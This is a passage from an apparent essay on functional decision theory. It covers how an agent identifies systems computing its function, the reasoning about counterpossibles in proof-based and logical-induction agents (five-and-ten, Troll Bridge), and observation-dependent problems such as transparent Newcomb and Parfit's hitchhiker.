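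Chalmers's first requirement suits functional decision theorists particularly well, because subjunctive dependence also concerns how systems would behave if an output were different. But they can't use his whole account as their test of sameness, because it distinguishes programs by their internal organisation. It therefore treats two different sorting methods as different computations, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want to vary them together. Functional decision theorists could instead say that a system computes a function if it implements, in Chalmers's sense, some algorithm for that function. This would exclude the rocks and still count the two calculators as computing the same function.

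Chalmers's answer would still leave the agent to choose how much detail to use in describing her computation. One brain can implement a very specific procedure and also, more roughly described, the procedure "compare the options and pick the best". Nearly everyone is her twin under the rough description, but perhaps nobody is under the specific one. Chalmers therefore answers the objection about rocks, but MacAskill's claim that FDT's advice is indeterminate still stands in this narrower form.

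*Pragmatic FDT* handles the choice of detail by having the agent search for useful matches between her own decision process and other parts of the world. She first works out what CDT recommends and how valuable that option is. Then she looks for likely isomorphisms. For each one, she finds the policy that would do best if the match is real and weights its value by the probability that it is, as in the calculation with q. She follows the best of these policies if it beats the causal option, and otherwise does what CDT recommends. She ignores the US economy because nobody has proposed a match between it and her brain that she could use.

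This gives her something she can act on, which Yudkowsky and Soares's criterion often doesn't. It also concedes part of MacAskill's case. *Pragmatic FDT* accepts that agents with different abilities to find matches will legitimately decide differently, so the right choice no longer depends only on what the other system is like. The approach also still needs an account of what makes a match real, because it uses the probability that a match is real.

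Other defenders reply that FDT's rivals have similar troubles. Demski, commenting on MacAskill's note, writes that the problems behind the indeterminacy affect other decision theories too, and that FDT tries to address them directly. Another commenter on LessWrong points out that causal graphs also lack firm foundations, since it is hard to say what an intervention fundamentally is. The comparison helps FDT only a little, because experimenters have well-tested methods for finding out what causes what, while functional decision theorists have nothing comparable for their graphs.

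### From a lesion to a simulation

MacAskill's other objection concerns cases between a statistical sign and a full simulation. Suppose that some physical process in the agent, like the lesion, both inclines her to take one box and causes money to be in the box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that a person examines the process and puts money in the box if the process will make the agent take one box. MacAskill presumes that FDT now recommends taking one box, and he finds it arbitrary that adding a person to the causal chain should change the recommendation.

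A functional decision theorist can deny that the detour matters. If the person only reads the process, as one might read a coloured dot, then setting the output of the agent's function doesn't change the process, and the agent still takes both boxes. Her choice changes only if the person works out what her function will output.

MacAskill also describes a series of cases in which the process becomes slightly more complicated each time, until it is a predictor simulating the agent. Somewhere in the series, FDT's advice must switch from taking two boxes to taking one, and he thinks it very implausible that a tiny physical change could change which choice is right.

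Flips of this sort occur in every theory that ranks options by their value. The caretaker who switches her sprinkler by remote control will run it if the cost is 6.4 and leave it off if the cost is 6.6. Nobody objects to this, because the two options are worth almost the same near the point where she changes her mind. The series of predictors can work in the same way if the agent is unsure what is inside them. Let q now be her probability that the prediction depends on her function's output with 99% accuracy, and suppose that the prediction is otherwise fixed. Taking one box is then better by $980,000 × q − $1,000, which changes continuously with q and equals zero when q is about 0.00102.

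This answer fails if she knows exactly how each machine works and sameness is all-or-nothing. One-boxing would then go from $1,000 worse than two-boxing to $979,000 better between two almost identical machines, and MacAskill would have good reason to object. To avoid such a jump, functional decision theorists need dependence to come in degrees, which requires a measure of partial similarity that they don't have.

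*Pragmatic FDT* accepts these flips in advice and finds more of them. Its agent takes both boxes when the predictor bases its prediction on nationality, and usually does the same when the predictor is a shrewd person relying on gut feeling. She takes one box when the predictor actually simulates her. If she becomes clever enough to tell whether she is inside the simulation, her best policy is to take one box if she is simulated and two if she is real. The advice changes because each case changes what she can influence by choosing a policy.

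*Pragmatic FDT* suggests vetting a predictor to find out where she falls, including with randomised trials that could expose reliance on something like a gene. Such a trial would have to vary how people decide. If a coin toss simply determined each participant's act, a predictor who didn't foresee the tosses would fail whatever her method. But an experimenter working with software agents could replace the decision procedure in half of them before the prediction, changing nothing else, and see whether the predictions changed accordingly. This would distinguish a predictor who models the procedure from one who relies on a superficial sign. It wouldn't identify a twin, because replacing the program in one room doesn't change the program in the other. To identify a twin, the agent still has to compare the two programs' code or their behaviour across many inputs.

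## Working out what follows from an output the computation does not have

Once a functional agent has decided which systems run her computation, she has to work out, for each of her options, what the world would be like if the computation returned it. But a deterministic computation has only one output for a given input. If her decision function outputs "one box" in Newcomb's problem, a world in which it outputs "both boxes" on the same input is as impossible as a world in which 6288 + 1048 is 7236. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible "if" clause a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares think FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of how to reason about counterpossibles.

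### Why logic gives no guidance

In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion). For example, anyone who reads a program whose only instruction is "refuse" can prove that it doesn't pay. If they then suppose that it pays, they have a contradiction and can derive from it that the program ends up with a million dollars, that it ends up with nothing, and that seven is even.

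Lewis's theory of counterfactuals doesn't help with counterpossibles. On his account, a counterfactual is true if its "then" part holds in the most similar worlds where its "if" part holds. This works for the butter that nobody heated, because somebody heated it in some possible worlds. But an impossible "if" part holds in no possible world, so Lewis counts all counterpossibles as true. "If my function had returned 'both boxes', the closed box would have been empty" is then true, but so is the same sentence with "full" in place of "empty".

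An agent might try to avoid impossible suppositions by asking what would happen if she decided by a different function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this variant FDT′. The agent has a list of functions f₁, f₂, …, imagines using each one, and then does what the best one would do. Her actual decision function, d, is the procedure that goes through the list, and it isn't on the list itself. But Newcomb's predictor predicts d. If the agent imagines running f₁ while the predictor still predicts d, the prediction no longer matches her choice. To restore the match, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts d predicts it as though it behaved like f₁. She is then asking again what would follow if d had an output that it may not have.

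A functional agent can sometimes avoid counterpossibles. If she had run f₁ since before the predictor studied her, the predictor would have studied f₁, and this is possible. Schwarz's suggestion that she suppose herself to be a different kind of agent works in the same way, and it is enough for the usual version of Newcomb's problem. But an agent who reasons this way would still defect against a distant twin, as would the agent who sets her own make-up. So a functional agent needs counterpossibles to cooperate with such a twin.

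### Drawing the arrows by hand

Yudkowsky and Soares would ideally give the agent an operator called "true", which takes a mathematical sentence and updates her probabilities to a scenario where that sentence holds. She could use it to ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. (Both are famous unproved claims about prime numbers.) To make a decision, she would pick the action a that maximises

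E(V | true("FDT(P, x)" = a))

and she would need no graph. Nobody knows how to define this operator, so Yudkowsky and Soares supply the graph as an input and reuse Pearl's do-operator. Somebody draws an arrow from the agent's decision function to the prediction, and the rest of the calculation is routine.

The weakness of this method is that whoever draws the graph must already have decided what depends on the function's output, which is the difficult question. The arrow from that output to the prediction represents the claim that a different output would have meant a different prediction. Someone who leaves out the arrow will get two-boxing from the same formula.

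*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* explains why an agent would struggle to draw the graph herself. If her model describes the world molecule by molecule, she has to separate the algorithms in it from the physical processes that run them. She then has to work out how her algorithm's output bears on every other algorithm, including those that never refer to hers but belong to people who know roughly how she behaves.

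Causal agents have a milder version of this problem because they have to represent an act as a single variable, even though many transistors or neurons produce it. If some acts take so much computation that the agent's hardware might overheat, a graph with one variable for the act may leave out that risk.

### Searching for proofs

An agent can do without a graph if she can prove what each policy would lead to. In the method that *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes, she has the source code of her environment, E(), and of her own decision procedure, A(). She reasons in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to describe what programs do. She lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, she goes through her policies and checks whether there is a proof of

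if A() = this policy, then E() = this outcome

She adopts the first policy for which a proof exists.

Suppose a researcher has obtained the original source code of a stock-trading program. He has written a virus that will cost both of them $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the program will pay. The possible outcomes for the program, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. The program first looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to 0. There is no proof that paying leads to 0, because the researcher blackmails programs that pay. There is a proof that refusing leads to 0, because the copy of A() that he studies would also refuse and he would then not release the virus, so the program refuses.

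Nobody had to specify that the researcher was studying a copy of the program. A proof about what E() returns has to account for every copy of A(), however well disguised, so the search for proofs identifies the connections that the person drawing the graph had to identify before. However, the method requires determining whether a proof exists, which no computer can always do, so *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* offers it as a definition of the best choice and not as a practical program. It also needs a proof of a definite outcome, which the agent can't expect to have when the outcome depends on chance.

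### Five dollars instead of ten

A more serious difficulty is that a proof of "if A() = 10, then ..." may exist only because A() isn't 10. *Embedded Agency* shows this with a version of the five-and-ten problem in which the agent reasons by proof. The universe, U(), returns 10 if A() returns 10 and 5 if A() returns 5. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of some sentence of the form

if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y

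where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If she finds a proof with x greater than y, she takes the $5. Otherwise she takes the $10. One would expect her to find no such proof, but if she searches for long enough, she always takes the $5.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns systems such as Peano arithmetic. If the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can prove P itself. With □ for "it is provable that", the theorem is

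□(□P → P) → □P

Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The argument goes as follows.

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. The agent searches for long enough to find it. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so she takes the $5.
3. The universe returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. She doesn't take the $10, so "A() = 10" is false. In classical logic a conditional with a false "if" part is true, so the second half of P is true as well.
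5. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. The agent's own system can prove this, because steps 1 to 4 rely only on the code of the two programs.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Her logic is valid, and P is true because she doesn't take the $10. Her mistake is to treat the second half of P as information about what she would get if she took it. *Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. More thinking won't correct the mistake, since the longer she searches, the more likely she is to find the proof. Experience won't correct it either, because she never takes the $10 and so never sees what she would get.

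Real agents have to limit their search for proofs, but a limit doesn't guarantee that they avoid this problem. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed. He applied it to programs that write proofs about one another, and showed that they can reach mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The reasoning that costs the agent $5 here can therefore be useful elsewhere, and simply banning it would lose that benefit.

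### Repairs for the proof searcher

*Embedded Agency* acknowledges that its example is slightly rigged, because the agent takes the $5 when it finds a proof and the $10 by default. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what the two actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and take the better action. This agent takes the $10, since it is very easy to prove that taking the $5 yields 5 and taking the $10 yields 10. But suppose somebody replaces the universe with a more convoluted program that returns the same results. The correct proof gets longer because it has to follow the program through all its extra steps. The spurious proof hardly grows, so the agent finds it first.

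The search that starts with the best outcome does better. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent first looks for a proof that some action yields 10. Suppose there were a spurious proof that taking the $5 yields 10. Taking the $5 in fact yields 5, so the system could also prove that the agent doesn't take it. But the agent would act on the spurious proof and take the $5, and the system could prove that too, so it would be inconsistent. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, then, the spurious proof doesn't exist, and the agent finds the proof that taking the $10 yields 10 and takes it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* credits Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with the general result that an agent of this kind always selects the best policy for which some outcome is provable.

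This repair works only when an agent evaluates her own options. For example, she might evaluate another program that always picks "Low" from the options "High", "Med" and "Low", which pay 3, 2 and 1. Peano arithmetic can prove that the program doesn't pick "Med", so by the principle of explosion it can also prove that if the program picks "Med", it gets 3. The method may therefore name "Med" as the program's best option. Such a program might have no options, just as a rock with "Low" written on it has none, but that answer requires an account of how complicated a program must be to have options. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* leaves that question open.

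The search also does badly in a game from Vladimir Slepnev. A person and an agent that can simulate her each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The person reasons that the agent will foresee whatever she writes, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. It treats her 9 as settled, even though she wrote 9 only because she expected it to do so.

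*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes a different repair. For each action, the agent considers a copy of herself that is identical except that it immediately takes that action on reaching this decision. She then looks for a proof of which copy does best. Every copy is a possible program, so she never supposes anything contradictory, and the copy that takes the $10 does best. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, however, the twin still runs the original program. The copy that defects does better against it than the copy that cooperates, so the agent defects. This repair avoids counterpossibles in the same way as FDT′ and fails in the same cases.

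### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the difficulty with counterpossibles is technical, not philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about claims such as "the twin prime conjecture is false", although either this claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. A functional agent only needs to answer questions like "how would this predictor's prediction change if my algorithm had a different output?", not handle every counterpossible. People are fairly good at noticing when somebody is predicting them and at thinking about how their behaviour affects the predictions.

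An agent who hasn't made up her mind is like a mathematician who supposes that an unproven conjecture is false, because neither knows whether she is supposing something impossible. Once somebody proves the conjecture, mathematicians have little reason to ask what else would be true if it were false. But an agent choosing between $5 and $10 has to ask what she would get by taking the $5 even if she knows that she will take the $10, and mathematical practice offers less help with that.

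To use the mathematician's kind of uncertainty, the agent needs probabilities for mathematical claims. Standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent who knew her own source code would already be certain of her action. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to every statement in a formal language and refines them over time. In the language of Peano arithmetic, these statements include the twin prime conjecture, the outputs of long-running computations and claims about the algorithm's own probabilities. The algorithm works like a betting market in which traders buy and sell contracts on mathematical claims, and the prices serve as probabilities. A trader who has spotted a pattern makes money until the prices reflect it.

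With such a market, the agent could condition on "my function outputs 'cooperate'" while still working out her decision. The claim would have a positive probability, so she wouldn't divide by zero. Given that claim, she would presumably also expect her twin to cooperate, since the twin runs the same function, without anyone having drawn an arrow to represent the connection.

The $5 mistake can survive in a market. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a wealthy trader who puts all its money into conditional contracts, which are void if their condition is false. In the five-and-ten problem, it might bet that the agent will get $5 if she takes the $5, and that she will get nothing if she takes the $10. No other trader has enough money to move the prices much, so the agent believes the prices and takes the $5. The trader's first bet was accurate and its second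 is void, so it has lost nothing and can do the same in the next round.

An obvious remedy is to make the agent take the $10 occasionally, so that the trader loses its second bet. Epsilon-exploration does this by having her take every action with some small probability. *Embedded Agency* adds that she must be unable to predict when she is about to explore. Otherwise she could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about her ordinary choices. One way to prevent such predictions is to make her take a different action whenever she is too sure which one she will take.

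Exploration shows the agent what happens when she does something unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when she does it predictably. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an exploring agent who applies to be a security guard. The interviewer can read her source code and wants a guard who wouldn't steal even if she could get away with it. The agent might benefit from stealing as a random experiment, because the interviewer may not foresee it or may see no point in punishing a single lapse, but stealing as a settled choice would make her look untrustworthy.

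The same thing would happen in Newcomb's problem if the predictor couldn't foresee the experiments. An agent who normally takes one box would take both on a random occasion, find $1,001,000 and conclude that taking both is better. After switching, she would occasionally experiment with taking one box and find it empty. Exploration would thus lead her to the same conclusion as a causal intervention on her act, for the same reason that a randomised trial does when the predictor doesn't foresee it.

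### The troll under the bridge

*Troll Bridge*, by Abram Demski, presents a problem that tests how agents reason about their own reasoning. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can stay put, which is worth 0 to her, or try to cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if she crosses safely and −10 if a troll blows up the bridge as she crosses. The troll will blow it up if and only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Hardly any mathematicians believe that it is, so it seems she should cross.

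Suppose she reasons in Peano arithmetic and takes the action for which she can prove the highest utility. She can then argue as follows.

1. Suppose that there is a proof that crossing yields −10, and that she crosses anyway.
2. She would cross only if she had also proved that crossing yields something better. Peano arithmetic would then contain proofs that crossing yields two different amounts. Since she does cross, it would be inconsistent.
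3. The troll would therefore blow up the bridge, and she would get −10.
4. So if there is a proof that crossing yields −10, crossing does yield −10.
5. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, and she stays where she is.

*Troll Bridge* compares this with the smoking lesion. In both cases an internal fault makes the agent more likely to do something and also causes her harm, and she avoids the act because it would be a sign of the fault. In the agent's defence, a program written like this really would cross only if arithmetic were inconsistent. But the householder in XOR blackmail can say something just as accurate about the link between paying and having termites. Anyone who thinks the householder should refuse because paying has no influence on termites should also think that crossing a bridge has no influence on arithmetic.

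It is less clear whether agents who use probabilities fail the test. In the version in *Passing Troll Bridge*, crossing safely is worth 1 and staying is worth 0.5. If the agent crosses because she is exploring, the troll blows up the bridge and she gets 0. An agent who normally stays crosses only when she explores, so every crossing she experiences ends in an explosion. Demski had outlined a proof, based on Löb's theorem, that an agent who uses logical induction would eventually stop crossing. *Passing Troll Bridge* calls the proof sketchy and reports that later discussion suggested the bridge might be passable.

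The proof depends on how the market reacts to other proofs. Löb's theorem applies only if a proof of disaster would stop the agent from crossing. Such a proof would stop her if prices moved to certainty as soon as it appeared. If a wealthy trader who favoured crossing could keep prices from getting there for a while, the agent might cross anyway, and the argument would fail. This helps the probabilistic approach somewhat, but it would be odd if whether an agent should cross depended on one trader's wealth.

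*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* blocks the argument at the same step in a more principled way. It treats counterfactual estimates as subjective, much as many statisticians treat probabilities. A rational agent's estimates must satisfy some coherence conditions, but a broad range of estimates can still be acceptable. An agent may then have a proof that she will be blown up if she crosses and still give crossing a high value, so the proof doesn't imply that she stays. However, this view permits her to cross without requiring it. Until somebody finds stricter conditions, it may also permit estimates that nobody would want to act on.

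### Changing a fact of mathematics

Philosophers of mathematics also need counterpossibles. Some North American cicadas emerge every 13 or 17 years, and one explanation is that a prime number of years helps them avoid predators with shorter cycles. If that explanation is right, it should make sense to ask what the cicadas would have done if 13 had not been prime. In 2017, Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley proposed answering such questions with structural equations, which researchers use to describe causal models. They include mathematical facts among the variables, change one of them and calculate how the physical world would differ. A functional agent similarly changes the output of her function and calculates what happens to the prediction.

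Deciding how far the change should spread within mathematics is difficult. If 13 were the product of two smaller numbers, some other facts about multiplication would have to change too, and someone has to choose which ones. A decision function raises the same problem. Each step in its code follows from the ones before, so if the output changes while the code and input stay the same, some step must go wrong. Suppose a predictor simulated only the first half of the agent's deliberation and guessed the rest. If the change comes in the first half, it alters what the predictor saw, but if it comes in the second half, the prediction stays the same. The equations don't determine where the change comes. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* asks which laws of logic would be violated if a program returned an output it doesn't return, and concedes that the question may be meaningless.

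Other philosophers keep Lewis's account and add impossible worlds, in which a contradiction can be true without everything else being true. A counterpossible is then true if its "then" part holds in the most similar of these worlds. This removes the explosion, but the agent now needs a standard of similarity. In the example of the two calculators that both show 7336, consider two impossible worlds where the sum is 7236. Both displays show 7236 in the first world, while in the second only the first display does and the other still shows 7336. The second world matches the actual one in more particulars, but a functional agent needs the first to count as closer. She can get this result by ranking the link between sums and displays above matching particulars, but that amounts to drawing the arrow by hand again.

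### The direction of logical dependence

According to *Operationalizing FDT*, which Vivek Hebbar posted on LessWrong on 13 March 2026, some logical facts cause others in a sense close to the ordinary one. For example, the fact that an agent's algorithm takes one box causes the fact that the predictor fills the box, and not the other way round. Hebbar proposes to find the directions of these causal arrows from patterns of conditional independence, as statisticians do for ordinary causes.

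In the garden example, the sprinkler and the rain are correlated, but for somebody who knows the season, the sprinkler gives no further information about the rain. If she also learns that the grass is wet, the two become correlated again, because one of them must have wetted it. Only some arrangements of arrows fit this combination. Now suppose that two predictors have separately modelled the same agent. Their predictions are correlated, but for somebody who knows what the agent's algorithm outputs, one prediction gives no further information about the other. This fits a graph in which the output is upstream of both predictions. It also fits a chain that runs from one prediction through the output to the other, so the pattern alone doesn't determine the direction of the arrows. Hebbar acknowledges that different causal graphs can share the same pattern of independence, but he expects that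 with enough variables one can usually find a pattern that rules out a wrong arrow.

Patterns of this kind appear only among facts of which the agent is unsure. Once she knows that her algorithm takes one box and that the box is full, both have probability 1, and no correlation remains. Hebbar considers two ways round this. The agent could go back to a time when she didn't know the facts, for example by using the earlier prices of a logical inductor. Or she could measure dependence by the arguments for the facts, which she can do even when she knows them. If L(A) is the length of the shortest proof of A, then A and B are dependent when

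L(A and B) < L(A) + L(B)

A proof of what either of the two calculators displays has to include the calculation of 6288 + 1048. A proof of what both display needs to include it only once, so it is shorter than the two separate proofs combined. Since people become confident of most things without a proof, Hebbar would replace proofs with heuristic arguments, which make a claim likely without establishing it.

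A commenter objected that this measure covers only positive dependence, where one fact makes another more likely. Writing two proofs one after the other proves both claims, so the shortest joint proof can't be appreciably longer than the separate proofs put together. The measure also shows the agent only that facts are connected. If her opponent always does the opposite of what she does, then "she cooperates" and "he defects" have overlapping proofs, but she still has to find out what he would do if she defected.

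*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* answers a conjecture by Scott Garrabrant that tied logical counterfactuals to the lengths of proofs. It uses a universe resembling Troll Bridge, in which one action yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and anything else yields 5. The post constructs a conditional that passes Garrabrant's test even though its second part doesn't intuitively follow from the first. This doesn't refute Hebbar's proposal, because he uses proofs to detect a link, not to calculate what follows from a false supposition. It is still a reason to check the graphs that his measure produces, and he says he would want to see whether they match his intuitions.

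Hebbar's full procedure begins with an intuitive guess at the graph, which the agent revises until it agrees with the patterns of independence. To evaluate an option, she removes the arrows that point into her algorithm's output, forgets what she has observed downstream of that output and conditions on the option. Hebbar acknowledges that a proper formalization would have to work without the initial guess.

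Hebbar also gives a case where the direction of the arrows would matter. Suppose you find a proof that you will either die soon or set fire to $10, but not both. Burning the money isn't upstream of your death. As in XOR blackmail, you give up the money if you condition and keep it if you intervene. He isn't sure anyone could be in this position, because it is hard to see how a person could prove such a thing if the two events had no logical connection.

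### Evidence for an arrow

Causal decision theorists can defend their graphs more easily, because an experimenter can find out what an act causes by assigning it at random. MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody has an equivalent procedure for logical interventions. We can often imagine what the world would be like if every instance of an agent's source code compiled differently, but we can't say, even in principle, how to find out by observation and experiment. They conclude that FDT has an "epistemic problem", and that solving it would require something like a formal theory of logical causality.

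Experiments can give indirect evidence about what depends on a computation. If two calculators agree on thousands of sums, we have good reason to think that both depend on addition. A researcher can test a predictor in a similar way, by giving the agent many different problems and checking whether the predictions match her choices, or by replacing her program before the predictor studies it. These tests change the input or the function. A functional agent has to suppose that the same function gives a different output on the same input, which no experiment can bring about. This step seems reasonable for calculators, where everyone agrees on what the displays depend on. For a predictor who relies on a partial simulation and some guesswork, the tests would show how well the predictions track the agent's choices on other problems, but not which part of the agent's calculation to change in this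 one.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by using an updateless form of evidential decision theory. An agent who follows it conditions on having a whole decision rule, before taking her observations into account. She needs only statistics about how agents with different rules fare, which researchers can collect by watching them. MacDermott and colleagues think the theory is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to disagree only in problems that may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion. This approach is attractive to someone who cares mainly about which choices a theory recommends. It won't satisfy Hebbar, who wants a decision theory to give the right answer for the right reason, though he is unsure whether his own intuitions are evidential or follow logical causes.

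## Handling observations that depend on what is varied

An agent who makes a causal intervention never has to suppose anything that contradicts what she has seen, because the effects of her act lie in her future and she can't have observed them yet. A logical intervention may require her to suppose such a contradiction. The output of her decision function may also have influenced a prediction that somebody made yesterday, and she may be looking at its result when she chooses.

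### A full box and a ride out of the desert

In transparent Newcomb, a variant by Gary Drescher (2006), the agent can see into both boxes and finds them full. The predictor, who is again right 99% of the time, put $1,000,000 in the second box only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full.

According to Yudkowsky and Soares, most people think she should take both boxes. Under CDT she compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, because her act can't empty a box. She compares the same figures under EDT, because she already knows what the boxes hold. Taking one box therefore isn't good news about the contents, as it was in the original problem, where one box was closed.

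In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. An agent who follows CDT or EDT sees nothing to gain by paying once she is safely in the city. If she knows this about herself, she can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave her behind.

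Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the two problems are equivalent. In each, somebody provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 only to people she expects to give up $1,000 afterwards. They suggest that some philosophers would nevertheless pay the driver but take both boxes because the hitchhiker's story has moral overtones. Refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. That is a good explanation, but it weakens the hitchhiker problem as evidence for FDT. People may want to pay because they care about keeping promises, which the payoffs leave out.

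To evaluate taking both boxes, a functional agent supposes that her function outputs "both boxes" when she sees that the second box is full. The prediction depends on that output, so in her hypothetical the second box is probably empty, which conflicts with the million dollars she sees in it.

### Keeping or forgetting what was seen

*Operationalizing FDT* lays out four procedures for this situation. The agent can cut the links into her option variable or leave them in place, and she can keep or forget what she has observed downstream of it. She then conditions on the option. A causal agent has nothing downstream to forget, so a definition of the causal intervention needn't mention forgetting. In the hitchhiker's case the four procedures lead to these choices:

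| | Keep downstream observations | Forget downstream observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the links into the option variable | Refuses to pay | Pays |
| Leave the links in place | Refuses to pay (this is EDT) | Pays |

Suppose the driver judges honest and dishonest travellers equally well, and the agent is now in the city. If she keeps that observation, paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs nothing, so she refuses. If she forgets it, the driver's decision varies with her output:

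Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Refuse: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

So she pays. With a perfect driver, an agent who keeps the observation can't evaluate refusing, because the probability of both refusing and being in the city is zero.

Cutting the links makes no difference to the hitchhiker, but it matters for the agent who has a proof that she will die soon or burn $10. She keeps her money only if she cuts them. Hebbar finds it unclear whether cutting the links is preferable.

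Forgetting is also difficult because the agent has to forget that she is in the city while remembering that getting there depended on the driver's prediction. If her knowledge is stored as a graph, she can erase the value and keep the arrows. Otherwise, she would need another way to separate the fact from the dependence.

### Letting the observation select the variable

Yudkowsky and Soares's formula makes the agent's observation part of the name of the variable for her output, so she doesn't have to forget anything. Her model of transparent Newcomb therefore has one variable for her output on seeing a full box and another for her output on seeing an empty one. The prediction depends on her output for a full box, and the prediction determines what the box contains and so which of the two outputs controls her body.

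Let q be the probability that she takes both boxes if she sees the second one empty. Suppose she sets her output for a full box to "one box". With probability 0.99 the predictor foresees this and she collects $1,000,000. Otherwise she finds the box empty, her other output takes over, and she gets $1,000 with probability q. The calculation for "both boxes" is similar:

One box when full: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

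Both boxes when full: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

Taking one box is better by at least $979,010, whatever q is, so she leaves the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the $10,010 as "$110,00". Their printed formula for this case also conditions on the box being full, which would bring back the comparison of $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, but their calculation rightly omits that condition.

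The agent uses what she sees to identify which variable to set, but not to rule out hypotheticals in which she would have seen something else. In the hypothetical for "both boxes", she almost certainly faces an empty box, so the output she is evaluating almost never controls what she does.

Schwarz objects to this feature because, in some cases, a functional agent evaluates an act by considering only scenarios in which nobody performs it. He concludes that FDT is about what would happen if FDT gave a certain output, not what would happen if the agent did the act. A functional decision theorist can accept that description, but then "if the agent did this" no longer has its ordinary meaning.

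### Rating policies before looking

The agent can reach the same choice by rating policies, rules that assign an action to each observation she might make. She rates them without first conditioning on what she has observed, which makes the evaluation updateless. Transparent Newcomb has four policies:

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | $990,000 |
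| One box | Both boxes | $990,010 |
| Both boxes | One box | $10,010 |
| Both boxes | Both boxes | $11,000 |

The best policy is to take one box if the second is full and both if it is empty. A functional agent who sets one output at a time does the same. One-boxing on a full box is better for every q, and the prediction doesn't depend on her response to an empty box, so she may as well take the $1,000 when the box is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer to formulate FDT with policies, but that this makes a difference only in certain problems with several agents.

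An agent who rates policies but still conditions on what she sees will take both boxes when she sees a full box, because every policy of doing so is then worth $1,001,000. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that to one-box, she must both choose a whole decision rule and stop conditioning on her observations. They attribute one-boxing in this problem to updatelessness rather than logical causation, because a causal intervention on the decision rule that the predictor studied would lead to the same choice.

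An updateless agent can still learn from experience. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and knows she prefers hummus. He suggests that an agent who judges by her earlier beliefs would choose avocado. Abram Demski replies that she would have used those beliefs to rate policies, and would have rated "choose whichever I turn out to like" above "choose avocado regardless". The best policy is usually to do what conditioning would recommend. It differs from conditioning when the policy itself affects what the agent observes, or what happens to her in situations other than the one she observes.

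Forgetting downstream observations and rating policies lead to different choices in a problem called logical counterfactual mugging. A predictor asks the agent for $100 because a certain distant digit of π is odd. Had it been even, he would have given her $10,000, provided he predicted that she would pay in the odd case. The digit doesn't depend on her output, so if she forgets only what is downstream, she still knows that it is odd and refuses. If she rates the policies by her beliefs before she learned the digit, when odd and even were equally likely, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so she pays. Hebbar acknowledges that an agent following his version of FDT doesn't pay unless she separately commits to being updateless about logical facts.

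Hebbar also has a reason for not conditioning on observations in general, which comes from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. On one common view, she should believe on waking that the probability of tails is two thirds, since tails produces twice as many wakings. Suppose that at each waking she can accept a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads. She knows that she will choose the same way both times, so she counts two wins for tails:

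⅔ × $2 − ⅓ × $3 = $0.33

She accepts. But she wins $2 in half the experiments and loses $3 in the other half, so she loses $0.50 per experiment on average. She has counted the extra waking twice, in the probability and in the payoff. If she keeps the original probability of one half, she calculates the loss correctly and declines.

Never conditioning on observations also has a drawback. Hebbar lets the agent learn from arguments she works through herself, but then she may not learn in the same way from an external calculator that carries out the same steps. He calls this boundary arbitrary and ugly.

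### Predictions that the agent could falsify

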